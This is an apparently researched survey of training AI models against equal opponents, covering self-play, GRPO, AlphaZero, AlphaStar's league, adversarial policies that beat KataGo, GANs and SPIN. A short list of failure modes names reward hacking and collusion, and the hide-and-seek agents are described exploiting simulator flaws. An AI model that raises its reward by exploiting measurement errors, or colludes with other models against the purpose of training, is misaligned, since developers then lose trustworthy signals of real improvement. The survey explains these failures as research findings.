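# Training AI models against opponents of equal strength: when it keeps working and how it fails

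## How a model learns from an opponent of equal strength

In reinforcement learning, a model produces a move or an answer, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Backgammon programs learned this way in the 1990s. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls reinforcement learning the dominant approach to post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on a large body of text.

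A reward is easiest to trust when it is based on ground truth, a correct answer or outcome established independently of the models in training. School mathematics problems have ground truth but persuasive essays do not, and in many other fields experts would have to write the problems and check the answers by hand. Letting models reward one another avoids that labour, and there are three main ways to do it.

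In a contest, two models play and the winner earns the reward. This is called self-play when the opponent is a current or earlier copy of the model. The reward can also come from a judge, a model or person who decides who won or how good an answer is. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a model as the judge, and in debate two models argue before a judge. The third source of reward is a group of peers, which are models of similar ability that score each other's answers.

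These arrangements differ in how much of the reward the models in training cannot influence. Any such part of the reward, or of the filter that selects training data, is called an external check. Examples include the rules of Go and the result of running a program. A contest with fixed rules has an external check from the start. A judge that reads arguments is a weaker safeguard because the models can learn what persuades it. Models that score each other have no external check unless somebody adds one.

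### Constant-sum games and their equilibria

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player gains only what the other loses, and the players cannot raise their joint reward by cooperating. If the total is zero, the game is zero-sum. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, a small poker game and a negotiation game. One player's final reward was +1, 0 or −1, and the other player's was the negative of that.

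A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players reach it by choosing each move a third of the time. Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from equilibrium by how much an opponent built to beat it could win. It is zero at equilibrium. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) computes it by adding up how much each player would gain by switching to its best reply to the other, then halving the total. Two players who always choose rock could each gain 1 by switching to paper, so their exploitability is 1.

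The same work applies the measure to Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards. Random play has an exploitability of 11/24, and equilibrium play has an exploitability of zero. Even at equilibrium, the player who acts first loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, so equally strong players can earn different average rewards depending on their seat. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average of the reward for each seat in each game and trained on the difference between each reward and that average.

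Exploitability can be computed exactly only in small games. The calculation for Kuhn poker covers 64 plans per seat and all six deals. Nobody can enumerate the strategies in Go or in a written argument, so the practical substitute is to train an attacker and measure how much it wins, which gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

### Why an even match teaches more

If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the model wins with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p). This variance is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.0475 at p = 0.95. A model that wins 19 games in 20 gets the same reward in almost every game, so the training algorithm has few differences in reward to compare.

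The effect is easy to see in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training algorithm described in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO has the model attempt the same prompt several times and judges each attempt against the others. The score that drives learning, called the advantage, is

A = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Earlier methods typically trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that GRPO instead estimates this from the scores of a group of attempts. If the model wins four of eight attempts, each win has an advantage of +1 and each loss −1. If it wins seven, each win has an advantage of only +0.38 and the single loss −2.65. If it wins all eight, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

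*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of such an empty group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the number of attempts. The chances for groups of eight are as follows.

| Win probability p | Reward variance p(1 − p) | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 66% |

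Nie and colleagues also measured this loss by training a nine-billion-parameter model on school mathematics in groups of four attempts. In one logged run, 69% of the groups gave no signal, and average accuracy over seven runs rose only from 25.5% to 28.4%. Groups of eight raised it to 81.7%. Changing the baseline so that every correct answer scored +1 and every wrong answer −1, whatever the rest of the group did, raised it to 73.8% with groups of four. An even match is therefore one of several remedies for groups that give no signal, and a developer who can use more attempts or a different baseline depends on it less.

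The variance also exaggerates how much the signal weakens in groups that do carry one. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) shows that, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the strength of each update follows the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.95, that falls from 0.5 to about 0.22, while the variance falls fivefold. To test whether focusing on problems of intermediate difficulty helps in practice, Kim and colleagues made a few trial attempts at each mathematics problem and spent the rest of the budget on those with a success rate between 12.5% and 75%. With 64 or 128 attempts per problem, ordinary GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many attempts to reach the same accuracy. With 16, it needed between 1 and 1.4 times as many.

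In those experiments, a hard problem takes the place of a strong opponent. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) make the argument directly for opponents in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. Under the Elo system, the probability of winning, p, is an S-shaped function of the gap between two players' ratings. Against a much weaker opponent the curve is almost flat, so a small improvement in play barely changes the result. The slope of the curve is proportional to p(1 − p), the same quantity as in the argument about problems.

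Self-play keeps matches even automatically, because the opponent improves along with the learner. When there is a pool of opponents, as in league training, the developer can aim for even matches. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a rule that picks each opponent with a probability proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the learner's win rate against it. This value is highest when the win rate is 50%. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a project on a card game, uses this rule for 70% of its choices and picks at random for the other 30%.

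The measured benefits of training against an equal opponent are modest. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), one type of agent learned the card game Big 2 by playing its current self, and won 80.5%, 50.2% and 32.5% of its games in three evaluations. It won 77.9%, 46.7% and 29.9% after training only against one fixed program. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), language models competed one-on-one on mathematics problems. Their accuracy ended at 87.5% when the schedule favoured opponents of similar strength and 86.1% when it favoured the largest differences in strength. Both runs were short, and training without opponents gave 85.7%.

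Two complications limit the argument. First, about 41% of those mathematics duels ended in a draw, since equally able models often solve or miss the same problems. If a draw counts as half a win and the other duels split evenly, the variance drops from 0.25 to about 0.15. Second, an average can hide large differences between problems. With groups of two, Nie and colleagues' model succeeded 32.5% of the time overall, which would leave 56% of groups empty if every problem were equally hard. The real figure was 90%, because the model always failed on most problems and always succeeded on many others. The same could happen with two players who have an even record. If the starting position settles every game, a model learns nothing from those games, even with an overall win rate of 50%.

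### Why the reward curve stays flat

When a model trains against an equal opponent, the reward stops measuring progress. In a constant-sum game with total c, the average reward of the two players is c/2 in every game, however well or badly they play. When one model plays both seats, the reward curve that a developer would normally watch during training is therefore flat, whether both players improve, stand still or drift away from the task. If two peers are trained separately, their rewards can differ, but the curve then shows only which of them is ahead.

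Liu and colleagues' self-play model won 52.3% of its games at step 16 of training, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384, each time against its own version from 16 steps earlier. Its win rate barely changed, but training of this kind raised the average score of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight reasoning benchmarks with answer keys. When the researchers removed the separate averages for each seat, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none and its benchmark score fell from 44% to 40%. The average reward of the two seats stayed at zero throughout this decline because the game was still zero-sum.

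Win ror loss against a fixed opponent can show a trend, but that trend is also hard to interpret. In the same study, the win rate against one unchanging commercial model rose from 0% to 62.5%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as exploitation of a static opponent. The win rates alone cannot establish that, since a player that was really improving would produce the same rise. The main support for their interpretation is that benchmark gains were smaller than under self-play.

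Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, had also found that reward curves did not reliably show when agents learned a new strategy, in their case in simulated hide-and-seek. Hiders earned +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers earned the opposite. Over hundreds of millions of games, the two teams went through six stages of strategy, from running and chasing to building shelters out of boxes and using ramps to climb into them. When the hiders learned the last defence, their average reward kept falling, probably because small teams had too little time to carry it out.

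Cross-play, in which checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from different times or training runs play each other, gives better evidence of progress than returns from self-play. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) used it to test Ataraxos, a program that learned the board game Stratego by self-play. During training the two sides earned roughly equal returns, which indicated that moving first brings no great advantage but did not show how strong the program was. The researchers then played 2,000 games between each pair of 22 checkpoints, and later checkpoints generally beat earlier ones. Ataraxos also played well outside training, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player.

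Differences in strength between versions of a model are often small, so measuring them takes many games. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of self-play in simulated badminton, played 200 rallies per pair of checkpoints and reports an uncertainty of about 7 percentage points either way when the score is near even. With 2,000 rallies, it would be about 2 points. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) scores its newest network against each past version over only the last ten games, where the margin is around 30 points, so a single score can reveal little except a very large difference in strength.

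Cross-play also has to include old enough versions of the model. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play relies on the assumption that a player that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. A learner that answers rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock beats its predecessor every time, but its exploitability always stays at 1. The cycle shows up only when the learner plays the version from two steps back and loses.

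Even a full table of match results measures only ability at the game. Showing whether the skill is useful elsewhere requires a test against ground truth or on a separate task. Baker and colleagues gave their hide-and-seek agents five such tests, including counting hidden objects and building a shelter. The agents learned faster and scored higher than both comparison groups on three of the five. This result is much less striking than the six stages of strategy seen in the game.

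### What decides which answer is better

Competition can show which model did better only if there is a standard for what counts as better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes this requirement in its definition of self-improvement, under which an evaluator always determines which version is better. The survey ranks evaluators from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and reports that demonstrated improvement is stronger with higher-ranked evaluators.

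An external check does not settle the matter by itself. The same survey describes training on programming tasks in which a verifiable pass-or-fail reward decided every score, and the success rate still rose and then collapsed within a single run. In hide-and-seek the physics simulator was beyond the agents' control, but it had flaws, and the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes across the playing area. What remains open is whether rewards from closely matched models keep pointing towards real improvement, and under which conditions they stop. Training can go wrong in four main ways:

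- Reward hacking: a model raises its measured reward by exploiting errors in the measurement instead of doing the task better.
- Collusion: models raise their joint reward at the expense of the purpose of the training.
- Cycling: each new version beats the last one, but the sequence returns to strategies that earlier versions could already defeat.
- Stagnation: training continues and ability no longer rises, sometimes after mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few types that happen to earn reward.

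## Self-play in Go and StarCraft II

The best-known successes of self-play come from board games. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go by playing only against itself, without records of human games. Later that year, Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in a program named AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

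### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaZero has one neural network with parameters θ. For any board position, the network outputs a probability for each move, written p, and a prediction v of the final result. Training repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, a procedure named Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has tried less often. The share of attempts that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π.
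2. The program chooses moves for both sides from π until the game ends.
3. The rules of the game determine the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term grows when the network predicts the wrong result. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search. The third discourages large parameters, and c sets its weight.

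The updated network then plays the next games. Because the search looks ahead, it usually chooses better moves than the network would alone. Imitating the search improves the network, which in turn improves the next search.

AlphaZero produces every quantity in the formula except z, the result of the finished game. z is the external check in this loop because neither side can influence how the rules score a finished game. If the network overrates a position, the games it loses from there lower its estimate. This only corrects estimates for the kinds of position that occur in its own games.

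AlphaGo Zero tested each new network against the best one so far and replaced the best one only if the new network won at least 55% of the games. AlphaZero dropped this test and kept updating a single network. It was then evaluated in 100-game matches against strong programs from outside its training run. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish, and won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

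### Cycles and fictitious play

A loop like this can keep returning to the same strategies, as the rock-paper-scissors learner in the previous section did. This can happen when strategies are non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but A loses to C. Players that change their strategies in small gradient steps can also cycle this way.

The classical remedy is fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951. The learner plays the best reply to the average of all past strategies instead of the latest one. Suppose the first move is rock, and the learner changes its move only when another would do strictly better against the whole history. It then plays paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times and paper 12 times. The learner still cycles through the moves, but the history becomes more balanced. The best reply to this history wins an average of 0.30 per game after 10 rounds,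 0.16 after 31 and 0.13 after 46, while the best reply to the learner's latest move always wins 1.

In two-player zero-sum games, the average of a learner's strategies over training converges to a Nash equilibrium if the learner finds a best reply each time. No training algorithm is guaranteed to do this in a game as large as Go. The result also applies only to the average, so a developer has to keep the old versions and cannot simply deploy the last one.

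### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. Many of its strategies have specific counter-strategies, so cycles are a practical problem. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how DeepMind's program AlphaStar dealt with these cycles by training in a league of current and past AI players.

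Ordinary fictitious play wastes many games on opponents that the learner already beats almost every time. The league therefore used a prioritised version, in which the chance of choosing an opponent is proportional to (1 − x) raised to some power, where x is the learner's win rate against that opponent. With a power of 2, an opponent that the learner beats 30% of the time is 49 times as likely to be chosen as one that it beats 90% of the time.

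The league trained twelve agents at once. Three were main agents, one for each of the game's races (playable factions). They played 35% of their games in self-play among the current main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league, with priority for the hardest to beat. The remaining 15% were against past main exploiters and against older main agents that they could no longer beat.

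Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. While an exploiter won less than 20% of its games against them, it spent half its time playing past versions of them that were closer to its own level. Once it could beat all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or reached a time limit, a frozen copy joined the league and the exploiter restarted from its initial parameters. Six league exploiters played past members of the whole league to find strategies that no member could beat. Each time a league exploiter added a copy of itself to the league, it had a 25% chance of restarting.

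After 44 days the league had created almost 900 players. The three main agents reached Grandmaster level, the highest tier on the game's official server, and were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

Vinyals and colleagues also compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment with one map and one race. Elo ratings measured strength against a fixed set of test agents. The last column gives the agent's win rate against whichever past version it did worst against, averaged over training.

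| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest first | 1273 | 70% |
| Current version only (plain self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
| Half current, half past with hardest first | 1540 | 71% |

Plain self-play learned quickly and came within 21 Elo points of the best rating, nearly an even match. However, it typically lost more than half its games against at least one of its own earlier versions, a weakness that the Elo rating alone does not reveal. Adding main exploiters to the mixed schedule raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824.

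The full league contained about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only around 200 among main agents alone. The main agents therefore mostly improved in a consistent direction, even though the game contains many cycles.

AlphaStar is weaker evidence than AlphaZero for learning from self-play alone, because it relied heavily on human data. Every agent started by imitating 971,000 recorded human games and was penalized during training for departing too far from human play. In the smaller experiment, an agent trained without human data reached an Elo rating of only 149, while one trained by imitation alone reached 936. Random exploration would almost never produce, for example, the thousands of coordinated steps needed to build and use an air force.

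The official rating does not establish that AlphaStar was hard to exploit, either. It played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not directly measure how it would do against people who played it repeatedly. Later work suggests that the league missed some weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gave each exploiter a specific goal, and these exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's. Strong play also seems to require less training computation than AlphaStar used, since *SCC* describes an agent that beat top professionals with about a tenth as much.

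### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by AlphaZero-style self-play and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

KataGo's parameters stayed fixed while the adversary played against it, and the adversary learned only from the moves it made itself. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to a strong version of KataGo, so the researchers started with early versions and moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose. They then gradually increased KataGo's search, which Go programmers measure in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

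The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. These wins could be seen as a technicality, so the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

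A second adversary, trained against the protected version, learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture it. The adversary also beat the unprotected version, winning all 1,000 games when KataGo did not search and 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting already much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

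The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the adversary, which is a poor Go player. This is the same cycle as in rock-paper-scissors, even though KataGo is superhuman. Researchers had earlier argued on theoretical grounds that games like Go become more transitive as players improve.

Humans can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

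Millions of self-play games did not expose this weakness, probably because both sides misjudge the same positions. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. To exploit this error in self-play, one side would have to aim for positions that its own network evaluates as lost, and a search guided by that network rarely explores them. The rules would have scored such games correctly, but KataGo seldom or never played them, so its value estimates went uncorrected. This explanation fits the evidence, although nobody has yet shown that it is the full cause.

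### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the ring was already forming. The original adversary then lost all 50 of its test games against a network from May 2023 that used 32 visits. But after further training against the repaired networks, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

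In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others. In one, an attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional neural network, in case the convolutional network was causing the weakness. They trained new attackers against each program, with the following results.

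| Defence | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. The other attacks in the table were variations on the ring. The defences helped. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers it had faced, and the attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits. Each defence worked well against known attacks, but KataGo did not learn the general lesson about rings that a human can explain to a beginner.

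The vision transformer result makes the type of network an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play itself is a likely cause. An opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration, leaving both sides with the same mistaken rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe. Their experiments did not test this directly, and deep learning in general remains a possible cause. Training against varied opponents, as in AlphaStar's league, might help but would take more computation.

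Finding attacks was the bottleneck, since the attacker's side of the nine rounds used 18 times as much computation as the defender's. If finding attacks took less computation, a developer could train against many more of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one candidate method, MADRID. It searches for game situations in which an agent makes mistakes, and it does this without training an attacker.

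### Strength against equals and exploitability

An Elo rating summarises how a player does against the opponents it has met, while exploitability measures how badly it could do against the opponent best suited to beating it. Self-play directly rewards a higher Elo rating, but it makes the learner less exploitable only insofar as the learner's own copies find its weaknesses.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game match against KataGo by two games to one. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a handicap as necessary for a match between a human and a top program. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) that in the deciding game Shin received two extra stones and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Pelrine had given a KataGo bot nine stones and won. The versions and settings differed, so the results are not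 exactly comparable, but the gap between receiving two stones and giving nine is very large.

Training a program to beat strong opponents may make it less reliable in other situations. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page offers a small network, posted in September 2025, that its creator appears to have optimised for matches against superhuman opponents. According to the accompanying note, it "might be fragile" and might play poorly when behind or in unfamiliar situations.

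In a few games, researchers can compare a learner with perfect play. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) uses one such game, in which an attacker tries to move at least one piece up to level K. Each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two sets, the defender destroys one set, and the pieces in the other move up a level.

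In this game, a piece at level i has a value of 2^−(K−i), which is its chance of reaching the top if the defender chooses at random. If the values total less than 1, the defender can always win by destroying the set with the higher total each turn. For example, with three levels to climb and seven pieces at the bottom, the total is 7/8. The attacker's best split is four and three. The defender destroys the four, then two of the remaining three, and then the last piece.

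Raghu and colleagues trained a defender against a perfect attacker and then tested it against an easier one that made uneven splits. The defender did worse, although the correct strategy was the same. A defender trained alongside an attacker that was also learning did noticeably better against the same unfamiliar opponent. A single network that learned both roles by self-play also defended clearly better than defenders trained against a scripted attacker.

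These results support training against a learning opponent, which presents more varied situations than a fixed one, even a perfect one. But they come from a favourable case, because the researchers used their knowledge of the best strategy to design the self-play procedure. The network only had to learn which of two sets was worth more, and nobody can simplify Go in this way.

### Language models that learn from games

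Skill learned through self-play in a board game does not transfer beyond that game. AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. For language models, researchers are mainly interested in whether the skill transfers, because few people need a language model to play simple games such as noughts and crosses.

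Liu and colleagues designed SPIRAL, introduced in the previous section, to test this. One language model plays both sides, with its current role given in the prompt. It writes out its reasoning before each move, and the reward at the end of the game applies to the reasoning as well as the moves. Earlier work used only one game, the word game Adversarial Taboo, and updated the model only between batches of recorded games.

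The researchers compared self-play with imitation of 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table gives average scores on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge, none of which involve the games.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
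| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play did better than imitation in every case. The three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points, but the other two gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Some of what the base models learned may therefore be general habits, such as working through a problem in steps, that ordinary post-training also teaches. Training on poker alone brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, so the other two games added little.

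To find the source of the transfer, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These figures are consistent with transfer from games to mathematics, but they do not show that these reasoning habits caused the higher scores.

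Self-play also worked better than training against fixed opponents. Training against an opponent that moved at random made the model worse. Training against two fixed models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, helped at first, but then the gains levelled off. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to self-play's opponent, which keeps adapting. However, the model won no games against Gemini at first, so it had little to learn from. A fixed opponent closer to the model's initial strength would have been a fairer test of whether adaptation itself matters.

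Training on several games also made the model better across different games. It won an average of 59.5% of matches against Gemini-2.0-Flash across six games, three of which it had never played in training. The best model trained on a single game won 52.9%. An instruction-tuned model without this training won 57.6%, so the advantage over ordinary post-training was only about two points.

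## A generator trained against a judge that also learns

Self-play left KataGo's ring weakness in place because neither copy of the program was trained to find it. Another arrangement trains one player, the judge, to find flaws in the other's output. The other player, the generator, produces images or text, and the judge learns to tell them from real examples. The generator earns reward by fooling the judge, so its output must become more convincing as the judge improves.

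### Generative adversarial networks

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this arrangement in 2014 as the generative adversarial network (GAN), and its best-known use is producing images. The generator G turns random noise z into a sample G(z). The judge, known as the discriminator D, sees real and generated samples and gives each a probability of being real. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) gives the objective as

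V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

The first average is over real samples x and the second is over the noise. The discriminator is trained to raise V and the generator to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. The generator cannot alter the real samples, which serve as the external check.

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator gives x a probability of being real equal to p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)), where p_data(x) and p_G(x) measure how common x is in the real data and in the generator's output. If the generator reproduces the data exactly, this equals ½ for every sample and the discriminator can only guess. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this state as the equilibrium of an ideal game with no restrictions on either player. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the game converges if both players can change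 their behaviour directly. Real networks can only change their parameters, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

Two failures come from an imbalance between the players. One is mode collapse, which happens when the discriminator learns too slowly. The generator's best reply is then to produce only the sample that the discriminator rates highest, because V scores each sample separately and does not reward variety.

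If the discriminator becomes too strong, the generator gets almost no gradient to learn from. The discriminator converts a raw score into D, the probability that a sample is real, and the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to that score is −D. When the discriminator is 99.9% sure that a sample is fake, the slope is only −0.001. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) measured the effect by fixing a generator and training a new discriminator against it. In one case, the gradient reaching the generator shrank by a factor of 100,000 within 4,000 discriminator updates. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) describes this as a dilemma, because a poor discriminator gives the generator inaccurate feedback.

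A common remedy is to have the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which makes the slope 1 − D, or 0.999 in the same example. But the 2017 analysis found that this version becomes very unstable as the discriminator improves.

### Why the two players can spiral

Even well-matched players can fail to settle. Take the game f(x, y) = xy, in which one player chooses x to make f small and the other chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. The slope of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so if both players take a gradient step of size h at the same time, their new positions are

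x′ = x − hy and y′ = y + hx.

The squared distance from equilibrium becomes

x′² + y′² = (x² − 2hxy + h²y²) + (y² + 2hxy + h²x²) = (1 + h²)(x² + y²).

Every step therefore takes the players further from the equilibrium. At h = 0.1 the squared distance grows by 1% per step. After 100 steps it is 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.70 times as large, so the distance is about 1.64 times as large. Each step also turns the players' position by about 5.7 degrees around the equilibrium, so their path spirals outward. Smaller steps slow the growth but never reverse it. If the players move in turn, they circle the equilibrium at roughly the same distance.

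*Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple GAN with the same structure. The generator adjusts the average θ of its output to match the average v of the data, and the discriminator adjusts its weights w. The payoff is w · (v − θ), which is the xy game with its centre moved. With a cap on the weights, ordinary gradient steps circled the right answer without reaching it.

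There are three main remedies. Optimistic gradient methods use twice the latest gradient minus the previous one to anticipate the opponent's next move. Regularisation adds a penalty that pulls each player towards a fixed point. Averaging uses the mean of all past positions instead of the last one. The table shows each remedy applied to the xy game with h = 0.1 and a starting distance of 1.

| Method | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps |
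|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient steps | 1.64 |
| Optimistic gradients | 0.61 |
| Penalties of 0.05x² and 0.05y² | 0.61 |
| Average of the first 100 positions, ordinary steps | 0.26 |

Each remedy has limits. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that optimistic gradients converge in games like xy, and *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) extends the result to a wider class, but neither result covers large networks in general. A penalty changes where training settles unless it happens to pull towards the equilibrium. Language-model training usually penalises distance from the initial model (a KL penalty), so the result is a compromise between the equilibrium and that model. Averaging is guaranteed to work only in games with a suitable shape and bounded parameters. Games between neural networks do not have that shape, and averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce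 a bad one.

### Self-play fine-tuning and its ceiling

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to text with a method named SPIN. The opponent is the model from the previous round, which answers a set of prompts. The new model learns to distinguish those answers from human reference answers to the same prompts, then becomes the opponent in the next round.

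SPIN needs no separate discriminator because it reads the judgement from the model's own probabilities. The score of an answer u is

r(u) = λ log [p_new(u) / p_old(u)],

where λ is a positive constant. For a reference answer y and an old model's answer y′, the loss is log(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))). Training lowers it by making the reference answer more likely relative to the model's earlier answer.

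SPIN started with a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model and 50,000 prompts, and raised the model's average score on a set of public benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. Continuing to train the model by ordinary imitation of the reference answers either didn't improve it or made it worse.

The training signal disappears when the old model's answers match the human data. If y′ is identical to y, then r(y) − r(y′) is zero for every new model, so the loss stays at log 2 and has no gradient. If the answers differ but come from the same distribution, the updates cancel on average. Chen and colleagues prove that the objective reaches its optimum only when the model's answers follow the distribution of the reference data. The human data therefore limit how good the model can become, because the judge learns to detect any difference from the reference answers, including improvements.

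Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, address the instability near that point. Instead of comparing the two scores, their method classifies each answer separately as real or generated. With equal numbers of each, the loss for a pair is

−log σ(r(y)) − log σ(−r(y′)),

where λ is 1 and σ is the S-shaped function that turns a score into a probability. If the two answers are identical, this loss is lowest at r = 0, which keeps the new model where the old one was. Under SPIN's loss it could drift anywhere. The table shows the average over ten benchmarks for Mistral-7B, which scored 48.4% before training.

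| Round | SPIN | SPACE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 50.2% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| 3 | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 48.6% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 48.6% | 52.4% |

Wang and colleagues attribute SPIN's decline to the vanishing gap. This explanation fits the scores only loosely, because SPIN had already dipped in round 2, before its peak. They also found that the scores of the reference answers fell during SPIN's first round, which points to a more direct cause. The gap widened in that round only because the scores of the generated answers fell faster. SPACE raised the reference scores, but it still aims at the same distribution, so the model approaches the same ceiling more steadily.

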